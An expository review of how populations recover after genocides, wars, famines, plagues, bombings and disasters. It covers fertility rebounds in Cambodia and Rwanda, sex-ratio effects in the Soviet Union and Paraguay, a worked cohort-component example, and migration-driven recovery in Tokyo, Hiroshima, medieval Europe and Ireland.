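Cambodia lost a far larger share of its people than Aceh did. Heuveline, in *The Demographic Analysis of Mortality Crises*, estimates that the political events of the 1970s killed more than two million Cambodians out of fewer than eight million, most of them under the Khmer Rouge. Heuveline and Poch, in *The impact of violence on fertility*, reconstructed fertility from birth histories, in which women list every child they have had and when each was born. Fertility fell by a third under the regime, then almost doubled between 1978 and 1980, to above its pre-war level.

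Heuveline and Poch trace the baby boom to a two-year burst of marriages and to fertility within marriage that stayed above its earlier level for a decade. A burst of marriages would be expected after the regime had delayed couples' weddings. Postponement is a weaker explanation for the decade of higher fertility within marriage, which Heuveline and Poch see as a response to the deaths. Neal, Stone and Ingham (2016), in *The impact of armed conflict on adolescent transitions*, summarise the suggested motives as a desire for stable families and a stable population, at a time when children were still cheap to raise. But the effect of the deaths is hard to isolate, because the whole country had suffered, leaving no unaffected group of Cambodians for comparison, and the end of the regime changed much else besides the death rate.

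The 1994 genocide in Rwanda killed at least 500,000 people in about 100 days, most of them from the Tutsi minority. *The Effects of Conflict on Fertility in Rwanda* (Schindler and Brück, 2011) combines national surveys from 1992, 2000 and 2005 to compare women of the same ages before and after the genocide. It finds that women who had lost a child went on to have more births while widows had fewer, so having children still depended on marriage even with so many women widowed.

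*The Effects of Conflict on Fertility* (Kraehnert, Brück and colleagues, 2019) estimates how losing a child during the Rwandan genocide affected women's later births. Using surveys from 2000, 2005 and 2010, the paper compares women who lost a child between April and July 1994 with similar women who did not, all of them aged 10 to 45 during the genocide. At any given time in the following five years, a bereaved mother who had not yet had another baby was 31% more likely to have one than a woman in the comparison group. Over the whole period up to each survey, bereaved women had 10% more births, which is 0.3 extra births for a woman who would otherwise have had three more children.

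The surveys did not ask why a child had died, so the figures include some deaths from ordinary illness. Kraehnert and colleagues therefore looked at children who had died between 1990 and 1993 for comparison. The response to deaths during the genocide was stronger than the response to these earlier deaths, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant.

Women who had lost a brother or sister instead had 5% fewer births, with the largest drop among those who had lost a younger brother. Kraehnert and colleagues suspect that trauma was the cause. They found that the effect grew over time, whereas Schindler and Brück had found it only in the short term. Women also had fewer births in districts where the genocide had left a greater shortage of men.

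Birth histories from both countries are limited because only survivors can give them and people misremember or misreport dates. When Hill plotted births by month from Rwanda's 2000 survey, he found a peak in mid-1994, during the genocide, followed by a trough. He thinks the most likely explanation is that some births were recorded a few months too early to avoid the extra health questions required for every child born since January 1995. Large errors of this kind are less likely in Aceh, where the sample was drawn before the tsunami and interviewers returned every year.

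### Why studies of disasters find more falls than rises

After disasters in general, fertility falls more often than it rises. Lee and colleagues collected 50 studies of epidemics, natural disasters and industrial accidents, excluding wars. Of the 108 effects on births in these studies, 77 were negative and 26 were positive. Strid, Snead and colleagues reviewed only natural disasters in *Fertility and contraception among women of reproductive age following a disaster* (2022) and found no consistent pattern in fertility, either across or within types of disaster.

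Most of the apparent disagreement between the count by Lee and colleagues and the findings from Aceh and Cambodia comes from differences in what the studies measured. Many of the disasters in the count killed few people. Eight of the 50 studies concern the Zika virus, which mainly threatened unborn babies and so gave couples a reason to avoid pregnancy. Others concern contaminated tap water in American cities. The count therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when a large share of their neighbours have died.

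Birth rates were also already falling in many of the countries, so in a simple before-and-after comparison that decline looks like an effect of the disaster. Of the 46 estimates that allowed for existing trends, 59% were negative, a majority small enough to be due to chance.

The type of disaster makes a clear difference. Almost all the main results for epidemics and industrial accidents showed a fall in births, while those for earthquakes, storms and floods included both rises and falls. Lee and colleagues suggest this may be because people can tell when an earthquake is over, but not when it is safe to have a baby after an outbreak or a radiation leak. Infections and poisons can also damage fertility directly.

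Length of follow-up matters because any rebound in births comes after the fall. The studies began measuring births nine months after the disaster on average, which is when babies conceived during the worst of it would have been born. A study that ends soon afterwards will count postponed births as lost. Only 13 studies reported effects at several points in time. Five of them found a fall followed by a rebound, and just one, on the 1918 influenza in India, tracked births as they fell, rose above their old level and returned to it.

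Lee and colleagues found little support for many demographers' expectation that births rise more often where fertility is already high, although 78% of the increases after natural disasters occurred in countries with a total fertility rate above two. The number of children a woman already has seems to be a better predictor. In both Aceh and Rwanda, bereaved mothers with small families responded more strongly than those with large ones.

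The size of the death toll probably matters too. The 1995 bombing in Oklahoma City, which killed 168 people, led to less than one additional birth per thousand women over three years. Earthquakes in Pakistan and Turkey that each killed at least 15,000 people raised fertility by about a fifth of a child per woman, and the rise in Aceh was larger still. These are only a few cases, and the places differ in many ways besides the number of deaths.

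An average can also hide opposite responses to the same event. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, Black women's fertility was 4% below the expected level for several years, while white women's rose by 4%, according to the Population Reference Bureau's *How natural disasters can influence reproductive health and fertility*. Black neighbourhoods had suffered more damage and received less federal aid. After the 2001 earthquake in Gujarat, India, births rose by 9.5% overall but fell among highly educated women.

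The reviews aren't always reliable on individual studies. Both include a study of 252 teenage and young women in the worst-hit parts of Aceh. Lee and colleagues report that it found a strong fall in fertility, while Strid and colleagues report that its birth rate rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

### Births moved and births added

Suppose a woman plans to have two children, at 26 and 29. A tsunami strikes when she is 22, and she has them at 23 and 26 instead. A survey that follows her for the four years after the tsunami will count at least one extra birth, but she still ends up with two children. The earlier births make the population larger for a few years, and then the difference disappears, apart from a small lasting gain if her children also start families sooner. If she has a third child as well, that birth does make up for a death.

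Researchers have to wait until women have finished having children to know whether they had more children or only had them earlier. In Rwanda, the increase in births among bereaved mothers reversed in the long run, so they had some of their children earlier than they otherwise would have. In Aceh, the women who accounted for most of the increase had only just started their families when the five years of follow-up ended. Nobles and colleagues say they can't yet tell whether those families will be larger or merely earlier. Fussell, Burrows and Sastry (2025) report in *Learning From Natural Experiments to Accelerate Demographic Research on Climate-Related Threats* that the survey was repeated in 2014 and 2019, which should help to settle the question.

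Even if none of the 9,500 extra births in Aceh over four years would have happened otherwise, they replaced less than 6% of the roughly 170,000 people who died in Aceh and North Sumatra. At that rate, matching the death toll would have taken about 70 years.

Cambodia's baby boom was much larger. For a rough estimate of how much of the loss it could have replaced, suppose that the pre-war rate was 45 births per thousand people a year and, generously, that births ran a third above that for ten years after the Khmer Rouge fell. Of every 100 people alive in 1975, about 25 died under the regime, and about five expected babies were never born because fertility fell. The boom would have added about 12 people, or two-fifths of the combined loss, before subtracting those who died in childhood. The rest of Cambodia's numerical recovery had to come from ordinary growth or people returning from abroad.

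## The age and sex of the survivors

The number of births a population can have after a disaster depends on the age and sex of the survivors as well as their number. Deaths of girls and young women reduce future births most, because the children and grandchildren they would have had are never born, while deaths of old people barely change future births. Deaths of men can reduce births by leaving women without husbands. If 40 of every 100 men in a generation die and only married women have children, up to 40% of the women may remain childless. If unmarried women have children too, births may hardly fall.

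Events with the same death toll can have very different effects. Livi-Bacci, in *Demographic Shocks*, contrasts smallpox, which killed the young, with plague, which killed people of all ages. He also notes that an epidemic kills the frail first, so deaths fall below their usual level for a few years afterwards, which speeds up recovery a little.

### The cohort-component method

Demographers calculate these effects with the cohort-component method. They divide the population into age groups, carry each group forward in time using the survival rate for its age, and add the births expected from women of childbearing age. Full projections also add migrants and use age groups of one or five years, but three groups are enough to show how the method works.

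Take a country, counting only its women and girls, with 1,000 girls under 15, 800 women aged 15 to 29, and 1,800 women aged 30 and over. Each step covers 15 years and uses the same invented rates:

- 80% of the girls survive to join the women aged 15 to 29.
- 90% of the women aged 15 to 29 survive to join the oldest group, and 60% of the oldest group survive.
- Each woman aged 15 to 29 at the start of the step has an average of 1.25 daughters who are alive at its end.

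At these rates, the population stays at 3,600. The 800 young women have 1,000 daughters, 800 of the 1,000 girls grow up, and the oldest group gains as many women as it loses.

Now suppose that either a heatwave kills 400 of the oldest women or a massacre kills 400 of the women aged 15 to 29.

| Years after the event | Heatwave: under 15 | 15–29 | 30 and over | Total | Massacre: under 15 | 15–29 | 30 and over | Total |
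|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,400 | 3,200 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 15 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,560 | 3,360 | 500 | 800 | 1,440 | 2,740 |
| 30 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,656 | 3,456 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,584 | 2,984 |
| 45 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,714 | 3,514 | 500 | 800 | 1,310 | 2,610 |
| 60 | 1,000 | 800 | 1,748 | 3,548 | 1,000 | 400 | 1,506 | 2,906 |

After the heatwave, the population returns to within 2% of its old size in 60 years, although nobody has extra children. The heatwave killed women who had already had their daughters and would have died within a few decades anyway.

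The population keeps falling after the massacre because half as many girls are born in the next 15 years. Births then return to normal as girls who were under 15 at the time of the massacre have children. But 30 years after the massacre, the generation born just after it reaches childbearing age with only 400 women. Births halve again, even though none of these mothers was alive during the massacre. Demographers call this second dip an echo.

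The example exaggerates the echo by having it repeat every 30 years forever. Real women have children at ages ranging from their teens to their forties, so each echo is wider and shallower than the last. If the swings died down in this way, the population would settle at around 2,700. The massacre killed a ninth of the women and girls but would leave the country a quarter smaller permanently, unless birth rates rose as they did in Aceh. Killing 400 girls under 15 instead would leave it a fifth smaller, since some of them would have died before having children anyway.

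Livi-Bacci compares the number of girls under five with the number of women aged 30 to 34 to see whether a generation is large enough to replace its parents. In 1921, France had 74 girls for every 100 of these women and Germany had 85, mostly because so few babies had been born during the First World War. But the Soviet Union had 215 in 1923, despite war, civil war and famine. Many of those girls would die before 30, but the next generation of mothers would still be larger than the last. High fertility can therefore hide an echo in a growing population. Small generations can also result from low fertility without any disaster. In 2000, the ten largest rich countries had an average of 78 children under five for every 100 adults aged 30 to 34, close to the French figure for 1921.

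### The Soviet Union after 1945

The Second World War killed 26 to 27 million Soviet citizens, and about 20 million of them were male. A man aged 25 to 34 in 1941 had a 61% chance of living to 1946, compared with 96% at peacetime death rates. For every 100 women in their twenties, there were 91 men in 1941 and 65 in 1946.

Brainerd (2016), in *The Lasting Effect of Sex Ratio Imbalance on Marriage and Family*, used unpublished records from Soviet archives to study how the shortage of men affected Russian women. In 1959, there were still only 60 men per 100 women among Russians born in 1924, but about equal numbers among those born from 1935 onwards. Brainerd compared women of different ages within each of 75 regions, so that lasting differences between regions would not distort the results.

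She found that women were less likely to be married where men were scarcer. A fall of about 34 men per 100 women, roughly the size of the war's effect, reduced the share of women who were married by 5 percentage points, from an average of 62%. In towns, more women married men much older or younger than themselves.

Soviet law probably made the effects of the shortage worse. The Family Code of 1944, which was meant to raise the birth rate, taxed single people and couples with fewer than three children, and paid benefits to unmarried mothers. It also made divorce very difficult and freed men from responsibility for children they fathered outside marriage. Men therefore had less reason to marry, even though they had more women to choose from. Brainerd checked this against the 1926 census, taken when Russia had a smaller shortage of men, divorce was easy, and fathers had to support all their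 children. She found no clear effect of the shortage on marriage. That fits her explanation, but the ages in that census are less accurate, which could have hidden an effect.

About 16% of Russian births in 1959 were outside marriage, three times the American share. Brainerd's main estimate is that the wartime fall in the number of men added 68 births a year per 1,000 unmarried women, which is more than the average rate of 43. When she allowed for regional differences in another way, the estimate dropped to about 13. The shortage of men probably led to more births outside marriage, but it is hard to say how many.

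Her estimates for all births in 1959 vary just as widely, and the timing of births can distort figures for a single year. Brainerd has more confidence in the number of children women had over their lifetimes. She took this from later censuses in Belarus and Ukraine, which had lost similar shares of their men. There the same fall in the number of men reduced women's lifetime births by 0.15 to 0.20 children, or 7.5 to 10%, and raised the share of childless women by 3 percentage points, from an average of 10%. The women were at least 57 when the censuses counted them, so if healthier women were more likely both to marry and to live that long, the true effect was larger.

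Even so, the loss of births was small for such a large loss of men. If each woman had needed a husband of her own to have children, births could have fallen by about a third. Most of the births at risk happened anyway, because women married late, married outside their own age group or had children without marrying. *Unbalanced sex ratios in Germany caused by World War II* reports an even weaker lasting effect in Germany. Women who faced a shortage of men had fewer children when they were young but more than made up for it later.

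The war also prevented about 11.5 million Soviet births while it lasted. The small generation born in those years reached its mid-twenties in the late 1960s. By the arithmetic of the three-group example, births should have dipped again around then, whatever the balance of men and women.

### Paraguay after 1870

Paraguay lost a much larger share of its men. It fought Brazil, Argentina and Uruguay together from 1864 to 1870, and by the end boys as young as ten were serving in its army. Historians agree that women greatly outnumbered men afterwards but disagree about how many people died.

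In the 1990s, a Paraguayan army major came across the returns of an 1870 census in the defence ministry's archive. In *The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone*, Whigham and Potthast (1999) added up the returns and allowed for missing villages. They concluded that 60 to 69% of the pre-war population was missing, including some people who were prisoners abroad or in hiding. The historian Vera Blinn Reber had earlier argued that the loss was no more than 18%.

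Reber (2002), in *Comment on "The Paraguayan Rosetta Stone"*, objected that the census had complete figures for only 30 of 95 districts, and that refugees may have fled to the places it missed. Kleinpenning (2002), in *Strong Reservations About "New Insights into the Demographics of the Paraguayan War"*, preferred a count from January 1873 that found 221,079 people. Estimates of the loss also depend on the pre-war population, which nobody had counted since 1846.

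| Estimate | Before the war | After the war | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whigham and Potthast | 420,000–450,000 | 141,000–166,000 in 1870 | 60–69% |
| Kleinpenning | 389,000–457,000 | 221,000 in 1873 | 43–52% |
| Kleinpenning, using Reber's lower pre-war figures | 292,000–318,000 | 221,000 in 1873 | 24–31% |

Whigham and Potthast replied in *Refining the Numbers* (2002) that the missing districts were mostly forest and tiny settlements. They also pointed out that the 1873 count survives only in second-hand reports, while they had the original returns for 1870.

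Both critics argue that Paraguay could not have grown fast enough to reach its later population from such a low starting point. The census of 1886 counted 240,000 people, and its director later raised the figure to 330,000 because he thought the census had missed many people. To get from 166,000 in 1870 to 240,000 in 1886, the population would have had to grow by 2.3% a year, which is high but possible. Reaching 330,000 would have taken growth of about 4% a year, which is very hard to believe without heavy immigration. Starting from Kleinpenning's own figure, it would have taken nearly 3%, and he calls 3% unrealistic. A loss of around half seems the safest estimate, but the later censuses don't rule out 60%.

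Whigham and Potthast also argue that birth rates must have been unusually high after the war, because there were so many women and a foreign army was present. Women made up 48% of the population in the 1873 count, whereas they would have made up about 30% if there had been as many adult men as women. The country could therefore have had many births for its size, but only if women without husbands had children nearly as often as wives did.

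Church records show that many of them did have children. Alix-Garcia, Schechter and colleagues (2022), in *Country of Women?*, compared baptisms in Paraguay with those just across the border in Argentina. The share of children born outside marriage was 7 percentage points higher in Paraguay before the war and 22 points higher in the 1870s.

Paraguay's overall sex ratio recovered fairly quickly. The 1870 census found four or five women for every man of military age. The whole population had 1.39 women per man in 1886 and 1.16 in 1899. But among Paraguayans who had been of fighting age during the war, there were still about 3.5 women per man in 1886. As on the invented island, later births made the overall ratio more even but could not correct the imbalance in the wartime generation.

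By 1899, Paraguay had about 490,000 people, more than any of the pre-war estimates in the table. On Whigham and Potthast's figures, it would have had close to 800,000 by then if it had kept growing at its pre-war rate of about 1.7% a year.

Alix-Garcia and colleagues think the war still affects Paraguayan families. Censuses from the 1970s to the 2000s show that women head more households within 30 kilometres of the armies' marching routes. Women there are also more likely to be raising a child without being married, to have finished primary school and to have a job. The researchers suggest that the shortage of men changed attitudes to women's work, and that parents passed these attitudes on. They also considered whether the traditions of the Guaraní, the main indigenous people of the region, could explain the pattern, but found little sign of this when they compared districts by language.

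The evidence for such a long-lasting effect is mixed. Compared with women just across the border in Argentina and Brazil, Paraguayan women are about 10 percentage points less likely to have a job, and they lag further behind men in schooling. Alix-Garcia and colleagues trust the comparison within Paraguay more, because it holds national laws and institutions constant. But the whole country had lost so many men that even the least affected districts had two women per man. Being within 30 kilometres of a march route made only a small difference to the ratio, and that difference could be due to chance. The rise in births outside marriage had also disappeared relative to Argentina by the 1880s, and in the 1890s Paraguay's share was lower than Argentina's. It would be odd for a permanent change in family life to disappear within a generation and reappear a century later.

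### Simulated nuclear attacks

A nuclear attack on cities would kill men and women in more equal numbers than a war fought by armies. *The Postattack Population of the United States* (Lowry, 1966), a study for the RAND Corporation, simulates five nuclear attacks on the country. Lowry varied his assumptions about the damage and got fifteen possible outcomes, in which between 2% and 62% of Americans died. For each attack, he calculated the size of the surviving population, its make-up by age, sex and race, and its growth over the following decades.

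Lowry concluded that only imbalances of age among the survivors would matter, in either the short or the long run. This fits the three-group example, in which the age of the dead determines whether a loss fades or grows. The balance of men and women mattered so much in Russia and Paraguay because most of the dead were men. Lowry's conclusion is about the make-up of the population and doesn't mean that the country would recover quickly. At 1% growth a year, a population that had lost 62% of its people would need 97 years to regain its old number.

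The demographer David Heer worked on the same question for the US Office of Civil Defense, first in *The postattack demography of the United States* (Heer, Garrett and Nordlie, 1963) and then in a chapter of *Vulnerabilities of Social Structure* (Vestermark, Heer and colleagues, 1966). The 1966 volume points out that even a fairly light attack could leave many more orphans, which totals by age and sex don't show, and suggests placing them with relatives.

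The number of orphans depends on whether families die together. Suppose an attack kills 30% of adults. If parents are in different places and die independently, 9% of the surviving children lose both parents and another 42% lose one. If every family either survives or dies as a whole, there are no new orphans. The two cases can have the same death toll at every age, so a cohort-component projection would give the same result for both.

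Lowry and Heer both studied the population itself, not whether the survivors could grow food, run factories or keep a government going. *Vulnerabilities of Social Structure* leaves the economy and public administration to other chapters. Neither Lowry nor Heer could allow for nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, because scientists did not describe it until the 1980s. If harvests failed, the survival and birth rates in any such projection would be far too optimistic.

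*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, judged that even a few million people could sustain a reasonably modern economy in favourable conditions, if they could organise themselves. But it warned that a disproportionate share of the survivors would come from rural areas, and that they would lack some of the skills that industry needs.

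## Migration and the refilling of cities and countries

A place can regain its former population through migration as well as births. People who fled can return, and newcomers can move in from places the disaster didn't affect. Moves within a country don't add to its total population, so a city can refill within a few years while the country is still short of everyone who died.

### Tokyo after the air raids

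Tokyo prefecture had 7.4 million people in 1940, 3.5 million in 1945 and 8.0 million in 1955. Records of births and deaths indicate that migration caused most of the fall and most of the recovery, which cannot be seen from the population totals alone.

| Millions of people | 1944 to 1945 | 1945 to 1955 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in population | −3.8 | +4.5 |
| Births minus registered deaths | −0.1 | +0.9 |
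| Arrivals minus departures (the remainder) | −3.7 | +3.7 |

*The economic dynamics of city structure* (Takeda and Yamagishi, 2024) puts the number of civilians killed in air raids on Tokyo at over 100,000. The register must have missed many of them, since it shows only 47,000 more deaths in 1945 than in 1944. But even 100,000 deaths would be less than 3% of the fall in the city's population. Nearly all the rest of the fall was due to people leaving because of evacuation, military service or the loss of their homes.

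Over the next ten years, people moving in accounted for four-fifths of Tokyo's growth. Net arrivals roughly matched the earlier net departures, but the people arriving were not necessarily those who had left. In 1956, about 547,000 people moved to Tokyo from other prefectures and 379,000 moved out. With that much turnover, many residents in 1955 had probably never lived in the pre-war city.

Tokyo had already refilled once, after the 1923 earthquake. The prefecture's population fell by about 125,000 that year and passed its old level the next. *Urban Reconstruction and Population Redistribution* (2026) finds that, within the city, the burned area still had fewer households in 1935 than before the earthquake, while outlying areas had gradually grown. It concludes that a ruined city centre can regain its population while the make-up of its households changes permanently.

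### The test on 303 Japanese cities

The best-known study of bombed cities is Davis and Weinstein's *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points* (2002). American bombing destroyed almost half the buildings in 66 Japanese cities, killed about 300,000 people and left 40% of the residents homeless. Davis and Weinstein followed 303 cities from 1925 to 1965. About 80% of these had come through the war virtually untouched, so the two economists could compare bombed cities with the rest.

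They tested whether the cities that bombing had set back most between 1940 and 1947 grew fastest afterwards. Suppose bombing leaves a city 30% smaller relative to other cities. If it then grows at the same rate as the others, it stays 30% behind, and the coefficient in their regression is 0. If it makes up the whole loss, the coefficient is −1. Wartime growth depended on more than bombing, so they used only the part predicted by deaths and destroyed buildings per resident.

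For growth up to 1960, the coefficient was −1.05, which means full recovery. But if the bombers had hit fast-growing cities hardest, those cities might have grown quickly after the war anyway. When Davis and Weinstein allowed for growth before the war, the coefficient was −0.76 in 1960 and −1.03 in 1965. On this evidence, the typical bombed city needed 15 to 20 years to return to its earlier path. In the worst-hit cities, which grew by 55 to 96% between 1947 and 1960, government reconstruction spending contributed less than one percentage point of the growth.

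This is a kind of trend recovery, but only relative to other Japanese cities. If the war had left every city permanently a tenth smaller, the coefficients would have been the same. The test shows that Japanese people went back to living in the same places, but it doesn't show whether their total number recovered to what it would have been without the war.

It is also mostly a test of how cities recover after residents flee. In the 144 cities with casualties, an average of only 1% of residents died, and most of the missing residents were living elsewhere. The destruction of buildings strongly affected a city's wartime growth, but the separate effect of deaths was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

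Takeda and Yamagishi write that studies of wartime destruction have typically found only temporary effects on where people live, and they cite studies of bombing in Germany and Vietnam as examples. The German evidence is more mixed, because bombed cities in West Germany returned towards their earlier growth path but those in East Germany did not. The Vietnamese study compared districts about thirty years after the war, so it provides little evidence of how quickly they recovered. Takeda and Yamagishi also note that shocks other than wartime destruction often have lasting effects.

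### Who lived in Hiroshima afterwards

Davis and Weinstein recognised that returning refugees could explain most of their result, and pointed to Hiroshima and Nagasaki as exceptions. Their figures, which they say are too low, put the immediate deaths from the atomic bombs at 20.8% of Hiroshima's population and 8.5% of Nagasaki's. Yet both cities returned to their pre-war growth trends, Hiroshima slightly later than most cities.

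Hiroshima had 344,000 people in 1940, 137,000 in November 1945, 286,000 in 1950 and 357,000 in 1955, according to a table posted by the blogger nbakki in *Changes in Population of Hiroshima City 1920 2014*. The city passed its 1940 population within ten years of the bomb. Later figures are less comparable because the city has absorbed many neighbouring towns and villages. The City of Hiroshima's *Hiroshima today* gives a population of 1.17 million for August 2025, but the city now covers about 34 times its original area.

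The 1950 census gives some idea of who refilled Hiroshima. *Japanese Legacy Cohorts* (Ozasa, Grant and Kodama 2018) reports that the census identified about 284,000 survivors of the two bombs across Japan, of whom about 195,000 lived in Hiroshima or Nagasaki. About 159,000 of the 284,000 had been in Hiroshima when the bomb fell. If they were as likely as other survivors to live in one of the two cities, about 109,000 of them lived in Hiroshima in 1950 and made up 38% of its population. Even if all 159,000 had lived there, they would have made up only 56%.

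Babies born since the bombing probably accounted for another tenth of the residents. The remaining half or so had been elsewhere that day. Some were returning soldiers or evacuees and others were new to the city, but the census figures don't separate them. Davis and Weinstein are right that returning survivors can't explain Hiroshima's recovery, but former residents who were away when the bomb fell could explain part of it.

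Many survivors came back. *Conditions of the reconstruction in the atombombed cities, Hiroshima and Nagasaki* (Inami, 1953) reports that about 60% of those affected left at first, mostly for mountain villages, but 62% were living in the city by the time of writing.

### Why people return to a ruined city

Economists have several explanations for why people live where they do, and each makes a different prediction about what happens after a disaster.

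| Explanation | Why a place has many people | Prediction after a temporary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Advantages of location | It has a harbour, a river or flat land | Recovery, because these survive |
| Random growth | It has had a run of good luck | No catch-up, so the loss is permanent |
| Economies of scale | Firms, workers and customers gain from being close together | Recovery or lasting decline, depending on how much remains |
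| Economies of scale with expectations | People also go where they expect others to go | Recovery if people expect it, decline if they don't |

The recovery of Japanese cities counts strongly against random growth. Davis and Weinstein think it favours explanations based on the advantages of location. They also ranked 39 Japanese regions by population density and found a correlation of 0.71 between the rankings in 725 and 1998, despite the changes in Japan's economy over that time. But location can't easily explain why the five largest regions' share of the population rose from 25% in 1920 to 41% in 1998, which Davis and Weinstein attribute to economies of scale.

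If economies of scale were strong enough, a large shock could tip a city into permanent decline. Davis and Weinstein looked for such tipping points in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (2004), using data on eight manufacturing industries in 114 Japanese cities, and found no sign of them. Bombed cities typically regained their population, their share of manufacturing and even their particular industries.

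That doesn't rule out tipping points, however. If everyone expects a city to recover, people and firms will go back and it will recover, even though it could have declined. Takeda and Yamagishi argue that this happened in Hiroshima. They divided the city into 174 blocks and compared population density before the bombing, just after it and in later years. The bomb destroyed nearly every building within two kilometres of the centre. By November 1945, the area more than three kilometres from the blast had 142% of its earlier population, because survivors had fled there.

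By 1950, the centre was the city's main hub again. In a regression similar to Davis and Weinstein's, the coefficient was −0.71. Because the regression uses logarithms, this means that a block whose density had fallen by nine-tenths relative to the rest of the city would have returned to only about half its old relative density. Takeda and Yamagishi reply that they would not expect a full return, because the centre had been declining relative to the suburbs since before the war.

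The blocks are close together on a flat river delta, so they differ little in natural advantages. Altitude, access to water and the other characteristics that Takeda and Yamagishi measured did not explain why the centre recovered. They therefore built a model in which people choose where to live and work partly by how many others they expect to find there. They estimate that a 10% rise in the density of jobs makes a block about 1.9% more productive, and that a 10% rise in the density of residents makes it about 1.8% more attractive to live in. The model can produce the centre's recovery only when it includes these effects, and it then also has a second possible outcome in which the centre stays empty.

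The evidence that expectations helped Hiroshima recover is indirect. The second outcome exists only in the simulation, and Takeda and Yamagishi estimated the strength of the effects from data for 1955 to 1975, after the recovery. They suggest that the city's plans, its tram network, the ruins of its castle and surviving property rights encouraged people to expect a revival. The city's 1946 reconstruction plan aimed for 350,000 residents, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Documenting Hiroshima of 1946*. But that June, with food running out, the mayor urged anyone with land, family or friends in the countryside to move there temporarily, as Hiroshima for Peace recounts in *Restarting from Ruins*. The city also built only 3,000 public homes between 1945 and 1950, though the bomb had destroyed or damaged over 70,000 buildings.

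Part of central Hiroshima did not fill up again. Nakajima-honmachi, once a busy shopping district near the centre of the blast, is now part of the Peace Memorial Park, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center.

In other places, most of the people who leave never return, and many of Ukraine's refugees may not either. Odaka, a ward near the Fukushima nuclear plant, had 12,842 registered residents when the authorities evacuated it in 2011. Most of them survived. But ten years later, only 3,752 people lived in the ward, according to *Primary care clinic visits in formerly evacuated areas due to radiation disaster*. Almost half of those living there were 65 or older, compared with 28% of registered residents before the accident.

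### European cities after the Black Death

The Black Death is a better test of recovery from deaths, because it killed huge numbers of people but left buildings standing. *Pandemics, places, and populations* (Jedwab, Johnson and Koyama, 2019) covers 165 cities that held about 60% of western Europe's urban population. Between 1300 and 1400, each additional 10 percentage points of plague mortality reduced a city's population growth by 8.7 percentage points. Growth in a city that lost 60% of its people, as Venice did, would have been about 17 percentage points lower than in a city that lost 40%.

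After one or two centuries, the effect of mortality on city populations had fallen close to zero, and cities had on average regained their pre-plague populations. The mortality figures are rough. Jedwab and colleagues have estimates for 274 places, but only 177 of these have a percentage from historical sources. For 49 others, they converted written descriptions of the plague into numbers, and for 19 they used deaths among the clergy. They argue that the plague's severity had little to do with a city's prospects. The plague tended to be deadlier in places it reached early, or where it peaked in summer, when fleas were more active.

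Bombed Japanese cities recovered about ten times as fast as European cities did after the plague. One likely reason is that most of the Japanese cities' missing residents were still alive, whereas the plague had also killed many of the rural people who might have moved to Europe's cities. Japan was also industrialising, and its population was growing quickly.

Jedwab and colleagues think migration drove much of the urban recovery. In England, people abandoned more villages in areas where fewer people had died, especially far from cities. If each area had recovered through its own births, the worst-hit areas should have had the most abandoned villages. The pattern suggests that villagers left for places where the plague had made labour scarce and land plentiful. The countryside around high-mortality cities recovered about a century later than the cities did. Some of the cities' recovery therefore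 came from population loss elsewhere, and national populations could remain far below their old size.

Cities also varied widely around this average. Some collapsed permanently, while others ended up larger than before. Cities were more likely to recover if they had good farmland nearby, access to the sea or a river, or a place on established roads and trade routes. Jedwab and colleagues found no strong evidence that cities declined simply because they had become small, as economies of scale might predict. They interpret the pattern as Malthusian, with harbours and roads playing the same role as land, and they attribute most of the refilling to migration rather than extra births. The published version, *Pandemics and cities*, reports the same average recovery and also finds that land and trade were important.

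Bombing changed the size ranking of Japanese cities much less. Hiroshima went from 8th largest in 1940 to 10th in 1960, and Nagasaki from 12th to 11th. However, the European study covers two centuries, so the difference may partly reflect the much longer time that medieval cities had to rise or fall.

### Ireland after the famine

Migration can also prevent recovery, as it did in Ireland, where the population was over 8 million in 1841 and had halved by 1911. The famine of the 1840s killed about a million people and drove another million abroad, but roughly half of the decline came after the famine ended. The population did not begin to grow again until the late twentieth century. The Republic's 2022 census counted 5.15 million people and Northern Ireland's 2021 census counted 1.90 million, so the island still has about a million fewer people than in 1841.

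Ireland had enough births to recover from the famine. Censuses counted 6.55 million people in 1851 and 4.46 million in 1901, a fall of 2.1 million. Since 4.2 million people emigrated over roughly the same period, births must have exceeded deaths by about 2.1 million. If nobody had left and birth and death rates had stayed the same, Ireland would have had over 8.6 million people in 1901, more than before the famine. Couples might have had fewer children with more people competing for land and work, but by this rough calculation, emigration was the reason Ireland didn't return to its pre-famine population within about fifty years.

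Historians disagree about how much of that emigration the famine caused. Our World in Data attributes most of the later decline to other causes, but accepts that the famine gave mass emigration its impetus. However, large numbers of people had been leaving for decades before the famine, and they kept leaving long after living standards improved. The economic historian Cormac Ó Gráda calculates that, between the famine and the First World War, a young Irish person was more likely to emigrate than to stay.

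Ó Gráda argues that a famine can lastingly reduce a population only if it leads people to marry later or have fewer children. More Irish people married late or not at all after the famine, but it is unclear whether they were reacting to the famine or to rising incomes and longer lives. Married couples continued to have many children.

His argument is only about births, but a famine could also have a lasting effect through migration. The million people who fled in the 1840s could send money home for fares and help relatives find work abroad, which would have made it easier for others to follow. Better wages in America and Britain would have attracted Irish workers anyway, so the famine may have brought forward some departures and caused others. We can't tell from the emigration totals how many there were of each.

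## Populations that recovered slowly or not at all

Few modern countries have, like Ireland, failed to regain their lost population. In *Demographic and Economic Consequences of Conflict*, Kugler, Kook Kang and colleagues (2013) studied the most severe international and civil wars after 1920. They compared each belligerent's population and economy after the war with its prewar record, and found that every belligerent at least made up its population losses. Economically, the most developed countries recovered within a generation, less developed ones recovered only in part, and the least developed fell into lasting poverty.

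In *Demographic Consequences of Major Wars*, Fisunoglu (2024) analysed severe wars from 1914 to 2010 and found that populations tended to regain their pre-war level within a generation and often exceeded it, which he attributes to baby booms. Recovery was faster where governments had more political capacity, roughly the ability to carry out their policies. Foreign aid and education had no consistent effect.

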